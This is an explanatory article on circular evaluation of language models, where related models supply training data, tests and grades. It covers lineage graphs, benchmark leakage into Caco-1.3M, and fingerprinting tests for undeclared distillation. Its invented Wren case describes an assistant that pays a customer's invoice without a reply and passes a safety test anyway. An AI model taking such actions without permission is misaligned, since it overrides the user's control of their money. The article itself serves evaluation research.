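# Tracing Model Lineage Through Synthetic Data to Detect Circular Evaluation

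## How one model can supply the training data, the test and the grade

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text and then produces text of its own. Before releasing one, developers test it by giving it questions or tasks, grading its responses and reporting a score. People used to write nearly all of the training text and tests and do most of the grading, but language models now do much of this work. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that generate instructions, dialogues and whole training corpora, which developers then use to train and evaluate other models.

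When one model writes the training data, the test and the grades, the resulting score can be hard to interpret. The test resembles the training data from the start, and a model usually does well on a test that resembles what it learnt from. This is called circular evaluation, which means that the test items or grades depend on the target model (the model whose score or safety is in question) or on a related model, so that the relation itself can raise the score. Circularity describes how the test was set up, so a circular test may still give the right answer, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether it has.

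### The roles a model can fill

Synthetic data is text or other data that a model, called the generator, produces and that developers use to train or test models. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use "synthetic" more broadly, for anything an automated pipeline contributes to training, including preferences, rewards and attempted solutions that passed a check. The broader sense matters because a developer who trained only on human-written questions may still have let a model decide which answers earned a reward.

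A generator's raw output is uneven in quality, so a filter usually discards part of it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a model built to run on a user's own device, describes a typical pipeline. The first step invents personas, and a simulated environment supplies their email, calendars and documents. A judging step then discards conversations that fail grounding checks, so it shapes all of the student's training data even though it adds no text.

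The same pipeline simulates the user's side of the conversation. Tests also need a simulated user to talk to the target model. In an election-safety test that Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes, another AI model plays a user who tries over several messages to get Claude, the company's model, to break the rules.

The other two roles are the test writer, which composes the questions or scenarios, and the judge, which grades the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that writes the test an "LLM-as-a-testset", a model that grades the answers an "LLM-as-an-evaluator", and a model that does both an "LLM-as-a-benchmark". It uses "self-bias" to mean the advantage a model has on a test that it wrote or graded itself. In practice, one model often fills more than one role. In Petri, an open-source set of safety tests that Anthropic released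 in 2025, an "auditor" model simulates the scenarios, acting as both test writer and simulated user, and a separate judge scores the transcripts.

Developers hand these jobs to models mostly because people are slow, expensive and scarce. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists privacy limits, the need for specialist knowledge and the cost of annotation as the reasons good human-labelled data is hard to get. Web text contains little explicit reasoning, according to *It's All Training* (2026), and some site owners now block the programs that collect it. Xu and colleagues point out that models reach the top of a leaderboard within months of a benchmark's release, while a new human-curated test takes a lot of time and money to build.

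Anthropic gives a further reason to use model-written tests in its introduction to Bloom, a tool that writes new test scenarios on each run. A hand-built test may end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. This is called contamination. Newly generated tests partly remedy this problem, but they introduce another way for scores to mislead.

### Descent by weights and descent by training data

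A model can descend from another through its weights or through its training data. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learnt. In fine-tuning, a developer copies an existing model's weights and trains them further on new data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This does not require access to the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different architecture and come from a different company.

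The pipeline in *It's All Training* involves descent by both weights and data. Its developers, led by the French company PleIAs, wanted a training corpus made entirely of synthetic text, with Wikipedia articles as its seeds. They fine-tuned Gemma, an open model from Google, to write questions about the articles, and trained a second model to write answers and reasoning, using examples distilled from a frontier model. They then ran both models at scale to generate the corpus and trained new models on it from scratch. The question-writing model descends from Gemma by weights. The final models contain none of Gemma's weights but descend from Gemma and the frontier model by data, so comparing weights alone would not reveal this lineage.

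Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up the teacher's biases along with its skills, as well as proprietary material that the teacher took in by accident. They also warn that the teacher's undisclosed sources add to what is unknown about the student's training data.

A model's lineage is the record of which models and datasets it descends from in either way. The usual form for this record is a lineage graph, whose points are datasets and models and whose arrows show which were made from which. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for datasets alone, in which an arrow runs from an upstream dataset to one that draws on it. To trace circular evaluation, the graph must also include models, because models often generate the datasets.

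How close must two models be to count as related? Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three degrees, which they define for a generator and a judge but which work for any pair of roles:

- Same model: one model fills both roles.
- Inheritance: a developer made one model by fine-tuning the other, or by training a base model on the other's outputs. The relation counts in both directions, so a judge may be the generator's descendant or its ancestor.
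- Same family: the two are versions or sizes of one product line, with a common architectural design and largely overlapping training data.

These labels simplify what is a matter of degree. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what two models can share: training data, weights or a teacher, the procedure and vendor behind their safety training, and the tools and prompts around them. Choosing a judge from a different vendor removes only some of this overlap. Two vendors may have trained on the same public text, and models from different vendors are still closely related if they learned from the same teacher.

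### Four routes to a misleading score

The examples here are invented.

The training data may carry the content of the test. Suppose a generator has at some point read a public set of physics questions, and a developer asks it for 50,000 exercises to train a small model. One test question is about a stone that falls from a bridge. One exercise is about a bottle that falls from a balcony, and the same steps solve it. No sentence matches, so a search for copied wording finds nothing, but the small model arrives at the test having already practised that question. (Such an exercise is a semantic duplicate of the test item: the wording differs, but learning to solve the one is enough to solve the other.)

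A test written by a model may favour that model and others trained on its output. Suppose a model writes a 200-question cookery test. Most of the questions are about baking and roasting, which the model handles well, and they use phrasing typical of its own output. The model scores 95%, and a student model trained on its output, which has the same strengths, scores 92%. An unrelated model that is much better at fermentation scores 85%, because hardly any of the questions cover that subject.

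A judge may favour students trained on data from a related generator, a bias called preference leakage. Suppose two students answer the same questions and get the same facts right. One of them learnt from a generator that opens every answer with a one-line summary and ends with a caution, and its own answers follow the same format. The judge belongs to the generator's family and rates that format more highly, so it gives this student 8.5 out of 10 and the other 7.5.

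Finally, all the models may miss the same thing. Suppose one family of models writes a payment program, writes its tests and reviews it, and every model in the family treats a payment as a positive number. The program therefore has no check for negative amounts, so a customer who enters a payment of minus fifty pounds receives fifty pounds. The tests never try a negative amount, and the review doesn't flag the missing check.

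Ghanem sets out the arithmetic behind this, following older work on software that several teams write independently. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that the builder makes a certain kind of mistake on task $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the tester misses it. The share of tasks on which a mistake gets past both is

$$E[b(X)\,t(X)] = E[b(X)]\,E[t(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(b(X),\,t(X)).$$

If the builder errs on 10% of tasks, the tester would miss errors on 10% of tasks, and the two failures are independent, their covariance is zero and 1% of tasks end in an undetected mistake. If the tester fails on exactly the tasks where the builder errs, the covariance is 9 percentage points and 10% of tasks end in an undetected mistake. Each model's own failure rate is the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the overlap.

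The physics, cookery and format examples all involve inflation, meaning that the target model scores higher than it would on a fresh test from an unrelated source. The payment example involves a hidden fault. Every test passed and every pass was correct, so the score was not inflated, but no test covered the fault. An investigator can estimate inflation by swapping in an unrelated test or judge and comparing the scores, but has nothing to compare for a missing test until something outside the model family reveals the gap. Inflation and hidden faults are harder to separate in safety testing, because the score itself counts faults. A model that has practised the test's scenarios will behave well in them, and its inflated score then hides how it behaves elsewhere.

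A related judge can also push scores down. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper on testing search systems, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) repeat Soboroff's warning that a model which writes the reference answers becomes a ceiling on performance. If the target model gives a better answer than the reference, the test marks that answer wrong.

### Circularity, contamination and harmless reuse

Dietz and colleagues illustrate circularity with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If a tester labelled BM25's top ten documents, and only those, as relevant, and then measured how many relevant documents BM25 puts in its top ten, the score would be perfect however well or badly BM25 works. With language models, the circularity usually involves more steps and is harder to see, and it can arise by accident. A developer and a tester working independently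 can rely on the same underlying model or a similar prompt, a possibility that *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) raises about automated grading.

Ordinary contamination needs no such relation. A teacher writes an exam, a pupil posts it on a forum, and a developer collects the forum's text, so the exam ends up in a new model's training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines the effect as a higher score on the test than a clean model would get, where a clean model is one trained without any of the test's content. The evaluation in this example isn't circular, because no model wrote the questions or assigned the grades. The two problems can overlap when a generator carries test content into a student's training data, as in the stone and bottle example. That is only contamination if people wrote the physics test, but it is both problems if the generator wrote it. The two also need different repairs. Deleting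 every trace of the test from the training data fixes contamination but doesn't stop a judge model from favoring its own family's style.

Reusing a model is often harmless. If a model writes multiplication problems and a calculator works out the answers, the grades don't depend on the model's judgment. The calculator and human grading are both independent anchors, meaning sources of truth that no related model produced.

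Li, Sun and Deng make a similar distinction for training. They call a loop "information-closed" when a model learns only from its own outputs. A theorem called the data processing inequality then applies. Processing data cannot add knowledge that the data lacks, so if $X$ is the thing to be learnt, $D$ the data and $Z$ the trained model, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$, where $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The loop is "information-open" if it also has an external signal $S$, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, which raises the limit to $I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$.

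Their criterion, however, needs a further condition when applied to evaluation. They accept a frozen judge or a fixed teacher as an external signal because they need a reference that stays the same while the student changes. For a score, the reference must also be unrelated to the student, which rules out a frozen judge from the student's own model family.

A test graded by a program can still depend on the model being tested. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) describes a system that writes software for industrial controllers. One model writes the tests and the code in separate sessions, and the tests are final before any code exists, so the model cannot adjust them to fit the code. But the model also predicts the outputs that the tests expect, working from the same specification. The same misreading can therefore appear in both the tests and the code, and the program that runs the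 tests will then report a pass. So it matters where the expected answers came from. Even a sound answer key makes only the grading reliable. If a model writes its own arithmetic test and a calculator supplies the answers, the model can still make the test easy by avoiding long multiplication.

### An invented case: Wren

A small software company builds Wren, an office assistant that reads email and pays invoices. The company starts with the weights of an open model unrelated to any other model in this case and fine-tunes them on 200,000 conversations from Rowan, a large model that another company sells.

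For the safety test, the company uses Rowan Mini, a smaller model that Rowan's developer distilled from Rowan. Rowan Mini writes 500 scenarios about whether an assistant acts without permission, and it plays the user in each. Rowan 2, the next version of Rowan, grades the transcripts and marks 480 of them as safe. The company announces that Wren respects its users' wishes 96% of the time.

| Role | Model | Link to Rowan |
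|---|---|---|
| Generator | Rowan | Same model |
| Target model | Wren | Inheritance, by training data |
| Test writer and simulated user | Rowan Mini | Inheritance, by training data; same family |
| Judge | Rowan 2 | Same family |

The announcement mentions Wren, Rowan Mini and Rowan 2, three names from two companies. It leaves out the source of the 200,000 conversations.

Several dozen of those conversations involve a supplier who changes bank details at the last minute, and so do several of the test scenarios. Wren also announces what it is about to do as courteously as Rowan does, which Rowan 2 rates highly. Nobody has noticed that when Rowan asks for permission and gets no reply, it waits a little and goes ahead. Wren learned this habit from the conversations. Rowan Mini always answers when it plays the user, so the test never shows what Wren does without a reply. In the first week of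 use, a customer goes on holiday without replying to Wren's message about an invoice, and Wren pays it.

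## Mapping declared lineage from papers and dataset pages

Developers often disclose some of the sources of their models and datasets, but in scattered places. A dataset's page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, may list two sources, while the paper lists a third and a blog post identifies the model that generated the answers. An investigator can build a lineage graph by collecting these statements, then doing the same for every source they mention. This is a sensible first check because it requires no access to the models.

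Early lineage graphs were small. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) covered 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications in March 2023. By June 2025, Hugging Face alone hosted more than 1.8 million models and 450,000 datasets (Rahman, Gao and Ji, *HuggingGraph*, 2025). Recent projects use software to read the documentation.

### Building the graph

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li and colleagues give the reading to a group of agents, which are language models that can follow links and call other software. They trace datasets for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a problem solver. Each dataset goes through the same steps:

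1. Validate the dataset. The program skips anything it has already processed, confirms that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and fixes a release date, taking the upload date or the paper's date, whichever is earlier.
2. Retrieve its documents. One agent reads the dataset's page and looks for links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Others fetch these and strip out code, markup and irrelevant sections.
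3. Extract the sources. Several tracing agents read the collected text in parallel. For each source they write a record $\langle S, R, C, E \rangle$: the source, its relation to the dataset, the agent's confidence and the passage that serves as evidence.
4. Resolve names. Another agent merges duplicate records and converts informal names into Hugging Face identifiers, so that "MATH" becomes EleutherAI/hendrycks_math.
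5. Reject impossible dates. A source that appeared after the dataset cannot have gone into it, so the program drops the link.
6. Recurse. Every new source joins the queue. Tracing stops at a dataset that has no identifiable sources or that dates from before 2020.
7. Send doubtful cases to people, who review the links with low confidence.

How one dataset was derived from another matters as much as the link between them. Li and colleagues distinguish five kinds of relation: rewriting the questions, keeping the questions but taking new answers from a stronger model, generating new questions and answers from old ones, combining several sources, and copying a source unchanged. Copying preserves test questions word for word, while rewriting may leave nothing for a text search to find. Some pages describe a dataset only as "based on" another. The agent then guesses the relation from context or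 records it as copying, so an investigator should read the evidence passage before relying on that label.

Step 3 also requires the agents to ignore datasets that a paper mentions only as a benchmark or a point of comparison. This can be hard to judge. *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning* (Lin, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes Caco-1.3M, a set of 1.3 million questions with worked answers. MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, served as both a source and a test, with 7,500 problems used to build Caco-1.3M and the other 5,000 used for testing. An agent that dismisses MATH as a benchmark loses a real link, but recording MATH as a single point in the graph makes legitimate use of the training problems look like a leak of the test. Recording the two portions as separate points avoids both mistakes.

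The date rule can also reject true links. If a developer adds new material to an old dataset, the source is newer than the dataset's recorded release, so the program rejects the link. Hohensinner and colleagues note that data sources change over time and that earlier versions can become inaccessible. It is therefore worth saving a dated copy of each page and recording which version of a dataset each link refers to.

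### Depth and duplication

Li and colleagues started with 83 widely used datasets, traced their sources, and ended with 430 datasets connected by 971 links. About half of the datasets (212) had no identifiable sources.

Mathematics datasets tend to refine earlier ones repeatedly, so their lineage goes back further than that of general-purpose datasets, which mostly gather material from many places at once. MATH is a direct source for 19 other datasets in the graph, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is a direct source for 14. NuminaMath, which was built from older collections like these, is a source for another 13. An investigator who checks only a dataset's immediate sources will miss more in mathematics than in general conversation.

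*OpenDataArena* (2025), an earlier project from the same Shanghai laboratory, used a very similar pipeline on 70 datasets from the top of its own leaderboards. It reached 411 datasets and 941 links. The two graphs are nearly the same size, but their average depths, meaning how many generations of sources lie behind a dataset, are far apart:

| Field | Average depth, Li and colleagues | Average depth, *OpenDataArena* |
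|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.92 | 5.18 |
| Science | 2.82 | 3.71 |
| Code | 2.12 | 4.15 |
| General | 1.05 | 4.83 |

Even the order changes, with general datasets last in one column and second in the other. The most likely explanation is that the two averages include different datasets. In the newer graph, 68% of general datasets have no sources, and each of these would lower the average, whereas an average over leaderboard datasets would exclude most of them. Mathematics is deepest in both columns, which is probably the only safe conclusion from the comparison. Source counts also need careful reading. *OpenDataArena* traces one large dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, to 435 sources, more than the 411 datasets in the whole graph, so it presumably counts some sources more than once.

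The graph also reveals duplication. Open-instruct-v1 includes the Self-Instruct dataset both directly and through Alpaca, which drew on Self-Instruct. Li and colleagues counted entries whose instruction, input and output all matched exactly and found that 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant. Fast-Math-R1-SFT has the same structure but only 5.30% redundancy, and 17 of the 83 starting datasets exceed 1%. Two datasets with different names and publishers may therefore hold the same items, so a developer who trains on one and takes test questions from the other may be testing on training data.

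### How Omni-MATH reached Caco-1.3M

Omni-MATH is a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Li and colleagues searched training datasets for exact matches to 4,406 of its problems. They found 3,502 of those problems (79.48%) in DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and 2,554 (57.97%) in Big-Math-RL-Verified, both of which had incorporated the benchmark directly.

Lin and colleagues then used both datasets as starting material for Caco. Their paper lists MATH, DeepScaleR, BigMath and the coding dataset KodCode as sources, but not Omni-MATH. Caco nevertheless contains 1,672 Omni-MATH problems, or 37.95% of the benchmark. These problems make up only about 0.13% of Caco's 1.3 million entries, so someone browsing the dataset would be unlikely to notice them.

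Dropping one of the two sources would not have solved the issue. Their counts add up to 6,056, which is 1,650 more than the number of problems in the benchmark, so at least 1,650 problems are in both.

Nothing suggests that the Caco team hid anything. Seven of its eight members co-wrote the lineage study that reported the leak, and the team did not test its Caco-trained models on Omni-MATH. But later developers may get scores that are too high if they train on Caco, see no mention of Omni-MATH in its paper, and choose that benchmark for their own tests.

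Lin and colleagues report that their pipeline turns each source problem into a short program, from which a model writes a new question. Questions produced this way should rarely match the originals word for word, but a search of the content found 1,672 exact matches. Perhaps the published file also includes some source questions in their original wording. An investigator who relied only on the pipeline's description would have expected few exact matches.

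The amount that passes along a link varies a lot in other cases as well. TheoremQA, a benchmark of questions about theorems, has 564 of its 799 questions in Open-Platypus, 498 in OpenHermes-2.5, which drew on Open-Platypus, and 371 in AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which drew on OpenHermes-2.5. LIMO, a small mathematics dataset, is downstream of Omni-MATH through DeepScaleR, but Li and colleagues list no leakage for it. A path is a reason to search the content, and cannot replace the search. (They put the number of contaminated datasets at 19. Their results list 19 combinations of a dataset and a benchmark, which come to 15 different datasets.)

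*OpenDataArena* had already found the link from Omni-MATH to Big-Math, and another from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench to a dataset called DeepCoder. This confirms the links only weakly, because the two projects share a laboratory and a method. *OpenDataArena* also uses both benchmarks in its leaderboard, which ranks training datasets by the scores of models trained on them. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics and third in code on one base model, which *OpenDataArena* attributes to the breadth and diversity of the dataset's sources. Li and colleagues later found that the dataset contained 28.94% of Omni-MATH and 45 of 101 LiveCodeBench questions.

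Omni-MATH is one of nine mathematics tests, and LiveCodeBench is one of four coding tests. If each test counts equally, and the model went from failing every leaked question to answering all of them correctly, the averages would rise by about 3 points in mathematics and 11 in code. The reported gains are 37.7 and 18.5 points, so these exact copies can explain little of the mathematics gain but possibly a good part of the coding gain.

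### Adding the models

Li and colleagues' graph has nodes only for datasets. They record, for instance, that a dataset's answers came from a stronger model, but they don't give that model a node. Rahman and colleagues' graph also includes models. Of its 402,654 nodes, 68,634 are datasets and the rest are models. But its edges between datasets and models represent training, so a dataset that a model wrote has no edge from that model.

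*AI Supply Chains* (2025) proposes a broader kind of graph, with points for models, datasets and benchmark evaluations, and with training on a model's outputs as one of the possible dependencies. To check for circularity, an investigator needs arrows that run:

- from a model to another model that inherits its weights;
- from a model to the data or test it wrote, and from a dataset to any model trained on it;
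- from a filter to the dataset it helped select;
- from a judge to the scores it gave.

Caco shows how much this adds. Its sources are the four datasets already named. Its appendix supplies the models:

| Stage | Model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Turn source problems into programs | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Generator |
| Write new programs | A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Generator |
| Write questions and answers from the programs | Qwen3-8B | Generator |
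| Check that the reasoning agrees with the program | Qwen3-32B | Filter |

All four belong to Alibaba's Qwen model family. Lin and colleagues used the finished dataset to train a Qwen model, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model. On a lineage graph that includes the generators, all three descend from Qwen, even the DeepSeek and Llama models.

Links between versions of the same product are harder to draw because developers may not say what was carried over from one version to the next. A plain line labeled "same family" can connect them until a document supports an arrow from one to the other. For example, *Model Maps* (2026), which charts the ancestry of language models, reports that the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, includes text generated by its predecessor, OLMo 2.

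### Looking for a shared ancestor

Once the models are in place, the investigator can read circularity off the graph. Let $A(v)$ be the point $v$ together with everything upstream of it. For a target model $T$, a test $X$ and a judge $J$, the check is to list

$$A(T) \cap A(X) \quad \text{and} \quad A(T) \cap A(J).$$

If either list contains a model, the relation could affect the score. Because $A(v)$ includes $v$, the check also catches a target that wrote its own test or graded its own answers. The check counts models joined by a family line as one model.

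A shared dataset doesn't necessarily make an evaluation circular. If the test itself is upstream of the target, the finding is possible contamination. If the only shared ancestor is human-written text such as Wikipedia, the evaluation isn't circular. This second case will be very common, because many models learn from Wikipedia.

Caco's development included a small circular evaluation of this kind. To test whether their filters improved the data, Lin and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to grade 100,000 entries from a filtered version and 100,000 from an unfiltered one. It rated about 93,000 of the filtered answers as correct, against 88,000 of the unfiltered ones. But Qwen3-32B was also one of the filters, so some of the improvement may only reflect the use of the same model to select and grade entries. Lin and colleagues also trained a Llama model on each version and tested it on mathematics benchmarks,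 where the average was 21.8 with the filters and 20.8 without. The difference is small, but it is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Qwen3-32B's grades.

The graph for Wren, the invented office assistant, looks like this:

```
ILLUSTRATION (invented case)

Open model --weights--> Wren
Rowan --generated--> 200,000 conversations --trained--> Wren   [target]
Rowan --distilled into--> Rowan Mini --wrote--> 500 scenarios  [test]
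Rowan ---same family--- Rowan 2 --graded--> transcripts        [judge]
```

Rowan is upstream of both Wren and the scenarios, and a family line connects it to the judge, so both checks come back positive. If the company replaced Rowan 2 with an unrelated judge, the second check would clear, but Rowan Mini would still write the scenarios and play the user. The open model that supplied Wren's weights has no connection to the test or the judge, so a graph of inherited weights alone would have made the evaluation look independent.

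### Errors and missing sources

Li and colleagues give no error rate for their extraction. They warn that the agents can invent links, and human reviewers check only the links that an agent marked as doubtful. Reviewers therefore don't see false links that no agent doubted or sources that every agent missed. An investigator can roughly estimate both kinds of error by checking a random sample of links against their evidence passages and reading a few papers from scratch to look for missed sources.

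All the tracing agents in this system run on the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so their mistakes may overlap. If three of them agree on how to read an ambiguous sentence, that is much weaker support than agreement between three independent readers. The evidence passage is the safeguard, since a person can check it without trusting any model.

Undisclosed sources are a bigger problem, and better extraction won't solve it. Li and colleagues say their system cannot recover a source that a dataset's creators forgot or chose not to report. Such gaps are common. Rahman and colleagues found that only 2.79% of the models on Hugging Face had a record of the models they derive from, and only 15.26% of datasets had a descriptive page. Those figures include many empty or abandoned uploads, but Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) still found gaps when they looked only at the 97,940 models with more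 than 100 downloads. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, they used a tool that compiles a machine-readable list of each model's components from its public page, and found that much of the model-specific documentation was thin or missing.

Datasets sometimes reuse public data without crediting the source. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced datasets for reinforcement learning in which an automatic check decides whether an answer earns a reward. It identified five core sources and found that later datasets had reused a sizeable part of the content from two of them without saying so.

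A graph should show these gaps. *Ecosystem Graphs* added a placeholder whenever a document named a dependency that nobody had described yet, and placeholders can also represent training data of unknown origin. In the Wren case, a graph drawn from the company's announcement alone would link the test writer to the judge and leave Wren attached to a placeholder. The shared-ancestor check would then find no ancestor that Wren shares with the test writer or the judge, and the result should be recorded as "unknown" rather than "unrelated".

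## Testing for lineage that was not declared

A lineage graph built from documents has gaps because some developers forget to list a source and others have a reason to leave it out. Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, as Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. A developer who did so anyway is unlikely to disclose it on a dataset page. An investigator can still test the models, because copied weights and model-generated training data both leave traces in how a model behaves.

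Most of the researchers who built these tests wanted to help a company catch anyone who had copied its model. An investigator checking a score for circularity has an easier job. The only question is whether the target model is related to the test writer or the judge, so the list of suspects is short. (It still needs some unrelated models as a baseline.)

### Agreement on the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only moderately, so a fine-tuned model often still picks the same next token as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) turned this into a test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. The tester only has to send prompts and read replies:

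1. Sample short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" is useless, because nearly every model continues with "be".
2. Send them to the suspected child, the suspected parent and a set of control models, which do similar work to the parent but are certainly not ancestors of the child.
3. Count how often the parent picks the same token as the child, and do the same for each control.
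4. Check whether the parent's agreement rate beats every control's rate by more than luck would explain.

Suppose a tester uses 1,000 prompts and ten controls. The suspected parent agrees with the child on 61% of the prompts, and the best control agrees on 52%. The average of the two rates is 56.5%, so the standard test for comparing two proportions gives

$$z = \frac{0.61 - 0.52}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.565 \times 0.435 / 1000}} \approx 4.1.$$

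The p-value is about 1 in 40,000, which is the probability of a gap this large if the true rates were equal. Ten controls give ten chances of a fluke, so Nikolić and colleagues apply a correction that keeps the total risk at 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05, and all ten must pass. The best control has the largest p-value, which is far below the strictest threshold of 0.005, so all ten pass and the result counts as a match. With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.10 and would not count as a match.

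Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 Hugging Face models, all small by current standards (at most 4 billion parameters). With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the matches the test reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of all real matches (recall). When they chose prompts on which the known models disagree, 500 were enough for similar accuracy.

More prompts raised the recall but lowered the precision. Suppose the suspected parent agrees with the child on 54% of prompts and the best control agrees on 52%. At 1,000 prompts that gap could easily be luck, but at 10,000 it is significant. Two models that learned from much of the same web text could easily agree with each other two points more often than the controls do, and with enough prompts the test will flag them as parent and child. A small p-value rules out luck but not shared training data, so the size of the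 gap matters too.

The choice of controls matters at least as much. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied benchmark. If all the controls are general models, any two coding models will look related. A control that itself descends from the suspected parent causes the opposite error, because its high agreement rate hides the real relation.

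### Shared wrong answers

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) found in *Stemma* that the agreement test also depends on how the models receive their prompts. Chat assistants normally get each prompt inside a template that marks whose turn it is, while models that have had only their first stage of training get bare text. When 56 models each received prompts in their recommended format, the test's AUC (the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated pair) was 0.556, barely better than guessing. When every model received bare text, the AUC was 0.988. Investigators should therefore send bare text when they can, but a commercial chat service may not allow it.

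Stemma replaces open-ended prompts with multiple-choice questions. From 3,000 exam questions, it keeps those where the source model gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, the model prefers that answer by a clear margin, and an unrelated model rarely gives it. Correct answers would be poor evidence of lineage because unrelated models give them too. The 40 best questions become the fingerprint.

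In one example the source was Qwen-2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version gave the source's answer on 39 of the 40 questions, and Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. With randomly chosen questions the counts were 32 and 21. Zhang and colleagues class Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated because it has a separate origin. That is right for a test of inherited weights, but for circular evaluation Qwen3-1.7B still belongs to the same family as the source. A negative result from such a test therefore doesn't rule out circular evaluation when the judge comes from the target model's vendor.

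Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma's AUC was 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%) and wrongly flagged about 7 of the 672 unrelated ones. That is good enough for checking one judge against one target. But screening a thousand unrelated models at the same threshold would produce about ten false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone on the score alone.

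The tester needs the source model's probabilities for each answer option, but only text from the suspect model. The suspect model must be able to handle multiple-choice questions, and a developer who knew where the questions came from could train it to answer them differently.

### The order of the training data

Both tests measure resemblance, and models can resemble each other without being related. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and its descendant.

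Their own test avoids the problem by using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle the data before training, and a model remembers what it saw late in training slightly better than what it saw early. A fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. A model that learned from exactly the same texts in a different order has no reason to show it. (A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of the earlier writing survive.)

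The tester takes a sample of the parent's training examples, gets the suspect model's probability for each, and checks whether examples the parent saw later in training tend to get higher probabilities. Because the parent's training data was shuffled randomly, the p-value is exact whatever data the suspect learned from. The correlations are small, between about 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clear with enough examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million.

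They also caught a mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. According to the documentation, its developers trained it on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but the test strongly suggests that they used the version with duplicates (p-value of $10^{-60}$). Even declared links may therefore be worth checking.

The test requires the parent's training data in its original order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could release part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test works best with the suspect model's token probabilities, although the tester can estimate these from the model's replies. If the tester has only text the suspect produced and cannot query the model, the simplest version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version, which retrains copies of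 the parent on reshuffled data, needs only a few hundred tokens but takes more compute.

An investigator who has both models' weights can test whether they are related without the training data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives exact p-values for whether two models started from independent random weights, under some assumptions about their architecture and training. It correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open models. The p-values are valid whatever data the models learned from, so the test would miss the link between Rowan and Wren, the invented office assistant whose training conversations Rowan wrote.

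### Sentence patterns inherited from a teacher

Finding a model like Rowan requires a test for whether one model was trained on another's output. The obvious test, comparing the student's writing with that of each possible teacher, hardly worked in *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025), which used small GPT-2 models as students and five larger open models as possible teachers. Scores based on shared words or similar meaning identified the teacher little better than chance. Teachers also did not reliably assign higher probability to their own students' text. Gemma, for example, assigned much lower probability to summaries from its own student than to those from other models' students.

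Grammar worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the small dog barked" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher from the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' text. On the students' text, it picked the right teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. This presumably works because students learn sentence structure along with content.

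The signal is real but weak. The classifier always picks one of the five teachers, so its answer will be wrong if the true teacher isn't among them.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how well the student predicts each candidate teacher's text, then subtract how well an earlier version of the same student, called the reference, predicted it. The reference is ideally a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from just before the suspected distillation.

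Their measure of prediction is the loss, $\ell$, which is the average negative log-probability per token. A lower loss means a better prediction. For a prompt $x$ and candidate teacher $T_k$'s answer $y_k$, the score is

$$f_k = \ell_{\text{reference}}(x, y_k) - \ell_{\text{student}}(x, y_k).$$

The tester sends a few hundred public prompts to every candidate, computes this score for each answer, and averages each candidate's scores. The candidate with the highest average is the likely teacher.

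The subtraction matters because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose an investigator suspects that Wren learned from Rowan, and adds two unrelated models, Larch and Alder, to the list. Larch writes short, plain sentences. The reference is the open model that Wren started from, and the losses are invented:

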